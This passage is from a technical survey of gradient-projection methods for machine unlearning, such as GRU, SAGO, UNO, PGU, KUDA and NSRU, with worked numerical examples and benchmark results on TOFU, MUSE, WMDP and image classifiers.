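ḡ_r = g_r − (g_r·g_f / ‖g_f‖²) g_f

and descend along it, with no ascent on the forget set at all. In the example, ḡ_r is (1.28, −0.96). A step of 0.1 lowers the retain loss by 0.26 and leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order, so it is not obvious why the model forgets anything.

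Curvature partly explains this. A trained model sits near a low point of the forget loss, so even a sideways step raises the loss. If the forget loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the step above raises it by about 0.013, compared with 1.6 for a step along the projected g_f. Ordinary training on retained data also tends to refresh the forget data, because the two gradients share a component. Projection removes that component, which makes forgetting easier.

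Mandal and Gottwald measure forgetting by counting how many generated images a classifier assigns to the forgotten class, so a generator can lower the count by drawing neighbouring classes instead. After their main method had removed the digit 1 from a model, the inputs that used to give 1s mostly gave 8s, the digit with the longest border with 1 in the model's internal map. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the retain loss included a term that taught the model to draw labradors when asked for golden retrievers. Much of the forgetting there can therefore be explained without projection.

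Mandal and Gottwald report that altering g_f can wreck the model unless the learning rate is well chosen, while altering g_r is stable and faster overall because it allows larger steps. Altering g_r was still slow on faces. After 659 steps, about 4 per cent of the generated faces were male, above the 2 per cent target.

Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that forgetting should take priority over retaining, because incomplete removal is unacceptable when the law requires a company to remove someone's data. They write unlearning as a bi-level problem that selects, among all parameters that minimise the unlearning objective, those with the lowest retain loss. In practice, BLUR keeps the whole unlearning gradient and adds only the component of g_r orthogonal to it. With both components at full weight, the example's update is (−1.72, −4.96). A step of 0.1 raises the forget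 loss by 2.5, as much as plain ascent does, but raises the retain loss by 0.34, compared with 0.6 for plain ascent.

They support the bi-level form with a small example in which the forgetting term, |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, is lowest anywhere between −1 and 1, and the retention term is (θ − 2)². The bi-level answer is θ = 1. A weighted sum misses this answer only if the weight on forgetting is below 1, so the example is better evidence for choosing a large enough weight than for abandoning weighted sums. Their measurements on MUSE's news articles are more persuasive. With NPO and a fixed retain weight, the combined update kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention at all four weights they tried.

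Reisizadeh and colleagues say that the reverse order, with retaining as the inner problem and forgetting as the outer one, worked badly on their datasets. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, argue for that order. A bi-level method typically takes several inner steps for each outer one, so if forgetting is the inner problem, the model takes several destructive steps before training on retained data can repair the damage. BLADE runs several steps of ordinary training on retained data, then takes one small forgetting step under a limit on the retain loss. A penalty weight rises quickly when the loss exceeds the limit and falls slowly afterwards.

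On MUSE's Harry Potter books, BLADE scored 0.818 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, and BLUR with NPO scored 0.742. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, scored 0.753 without any projection, so projection gave BLUR no advantage over a good forgetting loss on this test. BLADE's lead over BLUR does not show which goal should come first, because BLADE also uses a different forgetting loss and trains only LoRA adapters.

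Zhou and colleagues compared one-sided with symmetric surgery. They made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget by training it on random labels for the forget set, and averaged its scores for forgetting, retained accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference. The plain weighted sum scored 96.6, PCGrad (symmetric) 97.5 and surgery on the unlearning gradient alone (one-sided) 98.1, compared with 98.7 for retraining. The one-sided rule had better retained and test accuracy than PCGrad, even though, of the two, only PCGrad descends on the retain loss.

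### Projecting always or only on conflict

Bae et al. project at every step, whatever the sign of the inner product. They use g_f·g_r to estimate the forget set's influence on retained examples, and they want to remove that influence whether it is helpful or harmful. Mandal and Gottwald also project in both cases, while GRU and the methods of Zhou et al. and Xiao et al. change the unlearning gradient only when it conflicts with g_r.

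Projecting the forget gradient when it doesn't conflict with the retain gradient can weaken both forgetting and retention. Suppose the forget and retain losses have gradients g_f = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0). To first order, an ascent step along g_f with step size 0.1 raises the forget loss by 2.5 and lowers the retain loss by 0.6, which helps both goals. Removing the component of g_f along g_r leaves (0, 4), and a step of the same size then raises the forget loss by only 1.6 and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

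For language models the choice seldom matters, because the two gradients almost always conflict. Wang and colleagues found a negative cosine between g_u and g_r throughout unlearning on 5 per cent of TOFU. Reisizadeh and colleagues found it mostly negative on MUSE's news articles, for both NPO and gradient difference. On WMDP's cybersecurity task, Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.40 over 100 steps of gradient difference.

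### The whole model, one module or one parameter

GRU treats all the parameters as one vector, so a conflict in one module can be canceled out by agreement in another. Suppose two modules have one parameter each, with g_u = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 2). The modules contribute −6 and 8 to the inner product, which is therefore 2, and GRU changes nothing. Xiao and colleagues test and project each module separately, so they would replace g_u with (0, 4). Before they add g_r back, a step of 0.1 would lower the retain loss by 0.8 instead of 0.2 and raise the forget loss by 1.6 instead of 2.5.

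If every module's inner product is non-negative, their sum is too, so projecting by module keeps GRU's first-order guarantee. However, it prevents some forgetting that GRU would have allowed, because GRU makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraint.

SAGO, short for sign-align gradient optimization, applies gradient surgery to each parameter separately. Xiao and colleagues compare the signs of g_u and g_r at each position. Where the signs differ, SAGO uses the value from g_r, and elsewhere it uses the value from g_u, so no entry of the update opposes the retain gradient. In the basic version, both gradients have weight 1.

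If g_u = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 1) within a single module, their inner product is −2. PCGrad changes g_u to (−2.2, 4.4), and adding g_r gives (−0.2, 5.4). The first entry of this update still has the opposite sign to that of g_r, although the update's inner product with g_r is positive. SAGO gives (2, 4). A step of 0.1 lowers the retain loss by 0.8 with SAGO and 0.5 with PCGrad, but raises the forget loss by only 1.0 with SAGO, compared with 2.2 with PCGrad.

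Xiao and colleagues state that, with equal weights, SAGO always aligns more closely with g_r than their PCGrad variant does, but this is not true in general. For g_u = (10, 1) and g_r = (1, 1), which do not conflict, SAGO's update is g_u, which has a cosine of 0.77 with g_r. PCGrad's update is (11, 2), which has a cosine of 0.82. SAGO also does not guarantee forgetting. With g_u = (−3, 1) and g_r = (2, 1), its update is g_r, and a step along it lowers the forget loss.

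### How much conflict to tolerate

A developer may accept a small loss of utility in exchange for better forgetting. Zhou and colleagues build this into the constraint. At each step they choose the update d that solves

maximise g_u·d − ½‖d‖² subject to g_r·d ≥ −ε,

where ε ≥ 0 is the tolerated rate of increase in the retain loss. The solution is d = g_u + λg_r, with

λ = max(0, (−g_u·g_r − ε) / ‖g_r‖²).

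With ε = 0, this is GRU's rule. A larger ε leaves mild conflicts unchanged and removes only part of severe ones. It also allows some forgetting when the two gradients are exactly opposed. The retain loss rises by at most roughly the sum of ε times the step size over all steps, so a developer can limit the total rise in advance.

In the two-parameter example, ε = 2 gives λ = 1 and the update (−1, −4). This is the step that gradient difference takes with a fixed weight of 1.

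The table shows the first-order change in each loss under each rule in that example, where g_f = (3, 4), g_r = (2, 0) and the step size is 0.1.

| Rule | Gradient altered | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| BLUR, equal weights | Retain | +2.5 | +0.34 |
| One-sided surgery, ε = 2 | Unlearning | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| GRU, or one-sided surgery with ε = 0 | Unlearning | +1.6 | 0 |
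| PCGrad variant of Xiao and colleagues | Unlearning | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| SAGO | Both | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Descent along the altered retain gradient | Retain | 0 | −0.26 |

Computing g_u and g_r separately takes two backward passes. Zhou and colleagues avoid the second one by estimating λ from the retain loss itself. After each step they set

λ ← λ − β [(L_r(before) − L_r(after)) / α + ε],

where α is the step size and β controls how fast λ adapts. They then take one backward pass through L_u + λL_r, where L_u is the unlearning objective. Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, and the last step raised the retain loss by 0.2. The bracket is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so λ rises to 1.15 and the next step protects retention more. If the retain loss stays within the tolerance, λ falls.

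In their CIFAR-10 comparison, this implicit version scored 98.4, slightly above explicit surgery's 98.1. Its relative running time was 18.4, compared with 27.7 for explicit surgery and 15.7 for the weighted sum. They think the gradual updates help because an exact λ computed from noisy batches fluctuates.

### Encouraging alignment instead of projecting

Projection deals with conflict after it has appeared. UNO tries to steer the model towards parameters where there is less of it. Mandal and Gottwald minimise

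L_r + β cos²φ,

where φ is now the angle between g_f and g_r and β is a small constant. The penalty is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. Its gradient depends on second derivatives of the losses, which automatic differentiation can supply without storing the full matrix, but each step costs more. UNO-S alternates these steps with descent along the altered retain gradient.

UNO took about three times as long per step as surgery on handwritten digits and ten times as long on faces, but it needed far fewer steps. On digits, it brought the share of 1s below 2 per cent in 0.06 seconds, while descent along the altered retain gradient took 1.0 second. On faces, UNO reached the target in 0.5 seconds, while surgery had not reached it after 10.8 seconds. The difference was small on ImageNet, where UNO took 6.4 seconds and surgery took 7.6. Image quality was similar in all three cases. Yu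 and colleagues had found that a penalty similar to UNO's performed much worse than PCGrad for training robot policies, so the value of such a penalty seems to depend on the task.

The forgetting and retaining gradients did not have to become perpendicular. When the model learned to replace golden retrievers with labradors, the cosine between the gradients started at about 0.8 and fell under all three methods, including surgery, which has no penalty. After three UNO steps, the penalty was about a hundredth of the retain loss and hardly affected training.

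Mandal and Gottwald also tested whether the unlearned models still held the forgotten information by retraining each one on 20 forget examples. On digits, UNO's model recovered 27 per cent as much of the forgotten class as a model that had never seen it. On faces, it recovered 136 per cent as much. The altered-retain-gradient method gave almost the same figures. These are single runs with 128 generated images per measurement, but the face results suggest that a model can stop generating a class and still hold information about it.

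Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, reward agreement between the gradients. They evaluate the unlearning objective after a trial step on the retain loss and minimise

L_r(θ) + L_u(θ − αg_r),

where α is the size of the trial step. To first order, the second term equals L_u(θ) − αg_u·g_r, so minimising it favours parameters where g_u and g_r point the same way. UNO's penalty discourages agreement and disagreement equally, whereas this objective discourages only disagreement. On two sets of small photographs, Patel and Qiu found a higher cosine between the gradients during unlearning than with the ordinary weighted sum.

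They scored each method by its average distance from a retrained model on four measures. On CIFAR-10, with 10 per cent of the data to forget, their method's distance was 0.89 points, against 1.62 for the next best method. With half the data to forget, it was 2.62, worse than the 2.18 of SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set. The gain was clearest on a face-recognition dataset, where the distance was 0.10 against the runner-up's 2.82 with 10 per cent of the people to forget, and 0.95 against 2.01 with half of them. A trial step size of 0.01 worked best. Larger values made training unstable, and much smaller ones made the method behave like the weighted sum.

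Patel and Qiu tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on forgetting each of ten object classes in turn, as did Zhou and colleagues. On average, a classifier recognised the forgotten class in 0.04 per cent of images after the trial-step method and in none after implicit surgery. Image quality was also nearly equal, with distances from real images of 0.98 and 1.03. Whether a method projects the gradients or promotes alignment between them seems to make little difference on this test.

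### Results on language models

GRU helped most when the underlying method had destroyed the model's utility. On TOFU, forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value, and 0 means a perfect match with the retrained model. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B, which reduced utility from 0.63 to 0 and gave a forget quality of −16.9. With GRU, utility was 0.52 and forget quality −3.5. Shortening long updates without projecting them left utility at 0, so projection produced the recovery. With gradient difference as the underlying method, GRU raised utility only from 0.55 to 0.56 and forget quality from −13.5 to −12.4.

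Comparing models with different utilities can mislead, since a model that changes less usually keeps more. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed some of the original weights back into each unlearned model until it regained a fixed share of the original utility. When Phi-1.5, a smaller model, unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU with NPO and was restored to 90 per cent of its original utility, its forget quality was −35.3 without GRU and −18.2 with it, compared with −40.5 for the untouched model. GRU clearly improved the trade-off, but the result was still far from that of retraining.

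On WMDP, GRU raised the MMLU score of gradient difference from 25.9 to 30.0 and that of NPO plus a retain term from 47.2 to 50.3. The original model scored 58.1. On MUSE, GRU raised the best score for retained knowledge from 23.6 to 30.7, still far below the original model's 69.4. Every method, with or without GRU, reduced knowledge of the forget set to 0, whereas a retrained model scored 30.1, so all of them removed more than retraining would have.

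Wang and colleagues propose a method that needs no retain data. They fine-tune the model on one batch of forget data at a time and record how the parameters change. They remove the part of each change whose reversal would harm the rest of the forget set, then average what remains and subtract it from the model. They protect the rest of the forget set, even though the model must also forget it, because it also carries general language ability. On 5 per cent of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, the method scored 0.53 for utility and −7.3 for forget quality, compared with 0.49 and −10.9 for NPO.

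Xiao and colleagues obtained much larger gains on WMDP. They unlearned the hazardous text for 100 steps, with Wikipedia articles as the retain set, and tuned the methods to forget similar amounts before comparing their MMLU scores. On RWKU, they removed knowledge of 50 famous people at once from Llama-3-8B, used articles about 50 other people as the retain set, and tested the model on facts closely related to the removed ones. In the table, lower is better in the forget columns and higher is better in the rest.

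| Method | Bio forget | Bio MMLU | Cyber forget | Cyber MMLU | RWKU forget | RWKU neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO and retain loss | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
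| with PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| with SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO and retain loss | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| with PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
| with SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

With gradient difference on the biosecurity task, PCGrad raised MMLU from 25.1 to 53.0 while accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed at chance. SAGO's MMLU was 1.1 points higher than PCGrad's, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions was also 1.5 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore came from projection, and the choice of rule made little difference. On the cybersecurity task, summing the two gradients without projection had already kept most of the model's ability, so there was less to recover.

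Projecting by module also helped only a little. With gradient difference, PCGrad over the whole model reached an MMLU score of 51.0 on biosecurity and 58.1 on cybersecurity, compared with 53.0 and 58.5 by module. Xiao and colleagues give no error ranges, and the second difference is small enough to be noise. Projecting by module cannot explain why GRU scored only 30.0 on biosecurity with the same objective, since the whole-model version reached 51.0. A more likely reason is that Xiao and colleagues add the retain gradient back after projecting, although the two teams also used different learning rates and numbers of steps.

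Xiao and colleagues also ran GRU and BLUR on biosecurity. GRU with NPO and a retain term scored 42.1 on MMLU. BLUR scored 53.5 with the loss from RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random targets, and SAGO scored 54.1 with gradient difference. Each rule used a different forgetting loss, so the ranking is weak evidence of which rule is better. Results also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues reported 50.3 for the same GRU combination, with almost the same amount of forgetting.

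Measurements on the cybersecurity task show how the rules changed the updates. Each figure is an average cosine over 100 steps.

| Method | g_u and g_r | Update and g_u | Update and g_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| PCGrad | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

PCGrad and SAGO move the update toward the retain gradient and away from the unlearning gradient. PCGrad does not remove the underlying conflict, since g_u and g_r were more opposed during its run than under gradient difference. Even the plain sum had a positive average cosine with g_r, yet MMLU fell by 4.2 points. An update can align with the gradient from a batch of Wikipedia text and still damage abilities that the batch does not exercise.

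The same problem probably explains the poor results on RWKU, where the neighbouring facts are close to what the model had to forget, while the retain gradient came from articles about other people. Gradient difference scored 18.8 on neighbouring facts with PCGrad and 32.1 with SAGO, compared with 85.1 for the original model. SimNPO with SAGO had the best score, 56.9, but it also forgot less.

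## Protecting a subspace built from retained data

As the introduction's three-parameter example showed, projecting away from the average retain gradient can still let the loss on individual examples rise. With more examples, this projection may protect very little. Suppose four retained examples have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other, and a forgetting step would change their losses by 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Projecting away from the average gradient only subtracts the mean, 0.1, from each change, so the loss on the first example still rises by 0.3 instead of 0.4.

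Projecting away from all four gradients cancels all these changes to first order, and also protects any other example whose gradient is a combination of the four. Developers build such a subspace either from each layer's inputs when the model processes retained data, or from the gradients of individual retained examples.

### Why layer inputs are enough

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, Wx. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

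G = δxᵀ.

Every row of G is therefore a multiple of the input or, for a batch, a weighted sum of the batch's inputs. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) built the method in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* on this fact.

A descent step of size η on one example with input x changes the layer's output for a retained input x_r by −ηδ(x·x_r), so the interference is proportional to the overlap between the two inputs. The introduction's layer-by-layer projection, G − GMMᵀ, removes this overlap. If the orthonormal columns of M span the retained inputs, then MMᵀx_r = x_r for every retained input x_r, so (G − GMMᵀ)x_r = 0 and the layer's output for x_r does not change.

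For example, suppose a forget input is x = (2, 1, 2) with δ = (1, −1), a retained input is (1, 0, 0) and the step size is 0.1. Without projection, the step changes the layer's output by (−0.2, 0.2) on the retained input and by (−0.9, 0.9) on the forget input. Projection sets the first column of G to zero, so the output on the retained input stays the same and the output on the forget input changes by (−0.5, 0.5). Protecting (0, 1, 0) as well would reduce that change to (−0.4, 0.4). A layer can change its output on forget data only through the part of the input that lies outside the protected subspace.

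This result holds for steps of any size because a linear layer's output is linear in its weights, whereas projection away from a loss gradient works only to first order. The result also applies to deep networks. If the first layer gives the same output on retained data, the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the network. Biases and normalisation layers must also stay fixed, and Hoang and colleagues leave both out of their updates. The same reasoning covers convolutional layers, which apply one set of filters to every patch of an image, so each patch counts as an input.

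### Choosing how many directions to protect

With enough retained examples, the inputs to a layer usually span every direction, at least weakly. Protecting all of them would stop the layer from changing at all. Saha and colleagues therefore protect only the main directions, which they find with a singular value decomposition (SVD). They put the recorded inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix R and factorise it as

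R = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are directions at right angles to each other. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how strongly the inputs extend along each one. The "energy" of a direction is σ², and the method keeps the smallest number of directions k that satisfies

σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ ε(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the energies are 64, 16, 4 and 1. With ε = 0.9, two directions are enough, because they hold 80 of the 85 units.

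Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) applies this to a sequence of tasks:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Pass a random sample of the task's data through the network, record the inputs to each layer, and store each layer's main directions as M.
3. On the next task, replace each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ before every update.
4. After that task, record its inputs, subtract the part that M already covers, and add enough new directions to meet the threshold.

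GPM adds one forward pass over a sample and one SVD per layer after each task, plus the projection at every training step. It stores the basis M but no raw data. M grows with each task, so later tasks can change the weights in fewer directions.

### Projected-Gradient Unlearning

Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU), by Hoang and colleagues, uses the retained data in place of GPM's earlier tasks. Its forgetting loss for each image is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the true class, so minimising the loss lowers p. A small constant is included inside the logarithm for stability. Another term is meant to spread the prediction evenly over the classes, but with the sign printed in the formula it would do the opposite.

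PGU can find the retained subspace without the retained data. After the original training, the developer computes RRᵀ for each layer, where R holds the inputs from the whole training set. This is the sum of xxᵀ over all inputs, so the developer can build it up batch by batch. It has only d rows and columns for a layer with d inputs, and d is usually below 1,000 in the networks they consider. The developer stores its decomposition UΣ²Uᵀ and can then delete the training data. When someone asks for deletion and supplies their data again, the developer runs it through the model to get its inputs R_f and subtracts their contribution:

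R_rR_rᵀ = RRᵀ − R_fR_fᵀ.

The decomposition of the result gives the main directions of the retained inputs R_r.

Suppose a layer received the retained inputs (2, 0) and (1, 0) and the forget input (1, 1). The full matrix RRᵀ has rows (6, 1) and (1, 1), and its two directions span the plane, so protecting both would block every update. Subtracting the forget input's contribution, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), leaves rows (5, 0) and (0, 0), so only the direction (1, 0) needs protection.

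PGU applies its threshold to the sum of the singular values, not to the sum of their squares as GPM does. For the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 requires three directions, because the first two account for only 12 of the total of 15. The same threshold therefore protects more directions in PGU than in GPM. Hoang and colleagues used 0.9 for two of their networks and 0.95 for the third.

The main test of PGU used the 500 CIFAR-10 aeroplane pictures mentioned in the introduction. PGU's error was 9.92 per cent on the forgotten pictures and 9.86 per cent on test pictures, close to the retrained model's 9.28 and 9.78. PGU took 88 seconds, including less than 6 for the SVD, while retraining took 1,021 seconds. A membership inference attack scored 0.64 on the original model and 0.53 on the unlearned one, where 0.5 is chance.

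The close match on the forgotten pictures is partly due to the stopping rule. Hoang and colleagues decided when to stop by comparing accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on held-out pictures, which steers the forget error towards the test error. The low test error is better evidence for the projection, because the method had no retained data to repair damage with. SCRUB, an unlearning method that trains on retained data, had a slightly higher test error of 10.26 per cent and took 321 seconds.

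PGU can also handle repeated requests. Each round leaves the layer inputs on retained data almost unchanged, so the stored matrix stays valid and the developer only has to subtract the next batch from it. Hoang and colleagues removed four batches of 1,000 pictures, one after another. After the fourth, test error was 9.80 per cent, compared with 9.84 per cent for retraining. But error on the latest forgotten batch was 11.30 per cent, compared with 9.69 per cent for retraining.

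Plain projection worked less well for removing poisoned data. An attacker had swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, and the model had to unlearn the false labels and classify the pictures correctly. A mislabelled picture of a cat produces much the same layer inputs as a correctly labelled one. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that simple orthogonal projection "will compromise the unlearning process" in this case, because the needed correction lies largely inside the protected subspace.

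Their remedy came from *TRGP* (2022), short for trust region gradient projection, a continual-learning method for new tasks that resemble old ones. For each layer, TRGP selects the old tasks most closely related to the new one as the "trust region". Gradient steps remain orthogonal to the old tasks' subspaces, but training can also rescale the existing weights inside the selected tasks' subspaces. For a selected subspace with basis M, TRGP replaces the part of the weights W that acts there, WMMᵀ, with WMQMᵀ, where Q is a small trainable matrix that leaves the weights unchanged when it equals the identity.

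Hoang and colleagues used this only in the last linear layer, with the retained subspace as the trust region, and kept plain projection elsewhere. A continual learner can keep a separate Q for each task, but the unlearned classifier must apply its rescaled weights to retained images too, so those images lose their exact protection in the last layer. With half of the 50,000 training labels poisoned, the method raised accuracy from 45.4 to 83.1 per cent. A model trained on only the clean half reached 86.9 per cent, and the best competing method reached 68.3 per cent.

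### Subspaces without any retained data

PGU requires layer statistics stored after the original training. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer has only the model and the forget set. Its method, ZS-PAG, makes stand-ins for the missing data by slightly perturbing each forget image until the model assigns it to another class, normally the one the model had ranked second. About 100 stand-ins per class are enough. ZS-PAG runs an SVD on each class's layer inputs, combines the resulting subspaces, and projects the unlearning updates away from the combined subspace.

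An experiment on photographs of house numbers shows how much the choice of subspace matters. A classifier was trained on random labels for one digit to make it forget that digit. Before unlearning, it scored 95.5 per cent on the other digits.

| Projection | Accuracy on other digits | Accuracy on forgotten digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 5.9 |
| Away from a random subspace | 59.1 | 1.2 |
| Away from the estimated subspace | 95.0 | 1.5 |

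Restricting the update to fewer directions gave no protection by itself, and the random restriction did more damage than no restriction. The estimated subspace preserved almost all the accuracy, even though every stand-in was a slightly altered picture of the digit to be forgotten.

The full method also chooses new labels for the forget pictures, using an estimate of how each label would affect the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on those classes by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. After unlearning three digits from the house-number classifier, ZS-PAG kept 96.6 per cent accuracy on the rest, while the other methods that use no retained data kept 18 to 73 per cent. A membership attack identified 47.8 per cent of the forgotten pictures as training data, compared with 39.4 per cent for a retrained model, so some trace of them may have remained.

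These tests removed whole classes from classifiers. The method does not transfer directly to language models because it pushes forget examples across class boundaries, and a language model has no short list of classes.

### Relaxing the subspace for language models

In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use layer inputs to protect language models. In a few neighbouring layers, they change only the last weight matrix of the feed-forward block, which they regard as the main store of factual knowledge. The forgetting loss turns the model's hidden states on forget text away from their original direction.

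Before unlearning, the developer runs retained text through the original model, averages kkᵀ over the inputs k to each chosen matrix, and applies an SVD to the result. The directions with a singular value of exactly zero form the null space, where retained inputs have no component. Confining updates to the null space would leave the matrix's outputs on retained text unchanged, but it would also hinder forgetting, because forget text and retained text share many directions.

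KUDA therefore uses a "relaxed null space" that includes every direction with a singular value below a threshold τ. Raising τ gives the update more room to forget and weakens the protection. GPM and PGU set the share of the inputs to protect, whereas τ is an absolute number that depends on the scale of a layer's inputs, so a value that suits one model may not suit another. Fang and colleagues search for it in two stages:

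1. Set the forgetting loss to its strongest level and lower τ until a combined forgetting score, which runs from 0 to 1, drops below 0.9. In their example this happens at τ = 0.001.
2. Choose a slightly larger τ, such as 0.002, and then weaken the forgetting loss until the model keeps enough of its general ability.

On Zephyr-7B, KUDA cut average accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions from 51.6 to 28.0 per cent, while MMLU fell from 58.1 to 57.1. RMU, which pushes hidden states towards random targets, did nearly as well without projection, at 28.4 and 56.9. KUDA had a clearer lead on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that started at 56.5 per cent on the hazardous questions and 73.0 on MMLU. KUDA lowered these scores to 27.1 and 68.9, and RMU to 35.3 and 60.0.

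To isolate the effect of projection, Fang and colleagues combined each forgetting loss with either the relaxed null space or a weighted retain loss. They made the WMDP test harder by using harmless text on closely related subjects as the retain set. The other two columns are from MUSE's Harry Potter task. Lower scores are better in the forget columns.

| Forgetting loss | Protection | WMDP forget | MMLU | Books forget | Books retained |
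|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Weighted sum | 28.2 | 51.9 | 30.9 | 58.4 |
| RMU | Projection | 27.5 | 51.2 | 34.6 | 53.6 |
| KUDA | Weighted sum | 28.6 | 52.5 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| KUDA | Projection | 27.4 | 55.5 | 32.5 | 63.1 |

Projection improved results with KUDA's loss on both tasks. With RMU's loss, it made little difference on WMDP and worsened both measures on the books. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the losses. RMU's loss uses a distance between hidden states for both forgetting and retention, while KUDA's uses an angle for forgetting and a distance for retention. These results mean that a developer cannot assume a protected subspace will improve every unlearning objective.

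The projection itself took little time. On WMDP, recording the inputs took less than five minutes, the SVD took 9 to 19 minutes, and projecting the gradients added less than two minutes to each pass through the data. Choosing which layers to change took two to three hours per model, but the choice can be reused for later requests. With a corpus of 61,000 retained texts, a random sample gave similar results to the full set after small adjustments to τ.

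### Building the projection into LoRA

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, put the projection inside the adapter instead of applying it to gradients. If the columns of U are the main directions of a layer's inputs on retained text, the change to the layer's weights is

ΔW = sBA(I − UUᵀ),

where s is a fixed scaling factor and A and B are the usual trainable LoRA matrices. For any input inside the protected subspace, (I − UUᵀ)x is zero, so the adapter contributes nothing whatever values A and B take. Their method, NSRU, therefore needs no projection step during training.

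NSRU estimates U from one hidden-state vector per retained example, taken at the last token of the prompt or of the whole sequence. It computes at most 128 directions per module and keeps enough of them to capture 90 per cent of the computed directions' total energy. A module with 4,096 input dimensions therefore has at least 3,968 unprotected directions. NSRU protects inputs at other token positions only where they fall in the same subspace.

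NSRU's training loss combines a term that teaches the model a polite refusal for each forget question, a term that makes the original answer less likely, and an ordinary retain loss. When the forget set was 5 per cent of TOFU, the model never reproduced the forgotten answers in an extraction test. Its answers to retained questions scored 0.96 for overlap with the correct text, close to the original model's 0.98.

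NSRU's forget-quality p-value was about 0.000001, compared with 0.09 for NPO, so its model was easy to distinguish from a retrained one. This is expected, because NSRU's model was trained to refuse and a retrained model would guess. However, NPO's overlap score on retained questions was only 0.23.

Ju and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Overlap on retained questions | Model utility |
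|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary LoRA, no projection | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Projection, no retain loss | 0.30 | 0 |

Most of the model's protection came from the retain loss, and the projection added a smaller gain. The projection protected too few directions to replace training on retained data.

NSRU reduced Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 57.7 to 56.5. Accuracy on harmless biology subjects fell by one point, to 63.9. Every competing method in the comparison finished with an MMLU score below 29, but NSRU's lead is probably smaller than it looks. RMU scored 23.0, although Fang and colleagues obtained 56.9 with RMU on the same model, which suggests that the baselines were far from their best settings.

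### Subspaces built from gradients

Keeping every layer's output unchanged is stricter than retention requires, because a model can change internally and still give the same answers. Protecting one input direction of a layer with 4,096 outputs removes 4,096 dimensions from the possible updates, one for each output. Protecting the gradient of one example's loss, or of one model output for that example, removes only one dimension from the possible updates to the whole model.

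Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, protect a classifier's logits, the scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Their method, OGD, computes the gradient of a logit with respect to all the parameters, and a step at right angles to that gradient leaves the logit unchanged to first order. They prefer logits to losses because of how the loss gradient breaks down:

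∇L = Σ_j (a_j − y_j)∇f_j,

where f_j is the logit for class j, a_j the predicted probability, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the model already gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, every factor a_j − y_j has a size of at most 0.01. With a perfect fit, the loss gradient vanishes and there is no direction left to protect, while the logit gradients generally remain. Unlearning methods that use retain-loss gradients have the same weakness, since the original training fitted the retained data.

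Protecting every logit on every example would require storing too many gradients, so OGD uses only the gradient of the correct class's logit, for only 200 examples per task. After each task, it builds an orthonormal basis from these gradients with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which takes each gradient in turn, subtracts its components along the directions already stored, and stores the remainder. On later tasks, OGD subtracts from every update its components along the stored directions.

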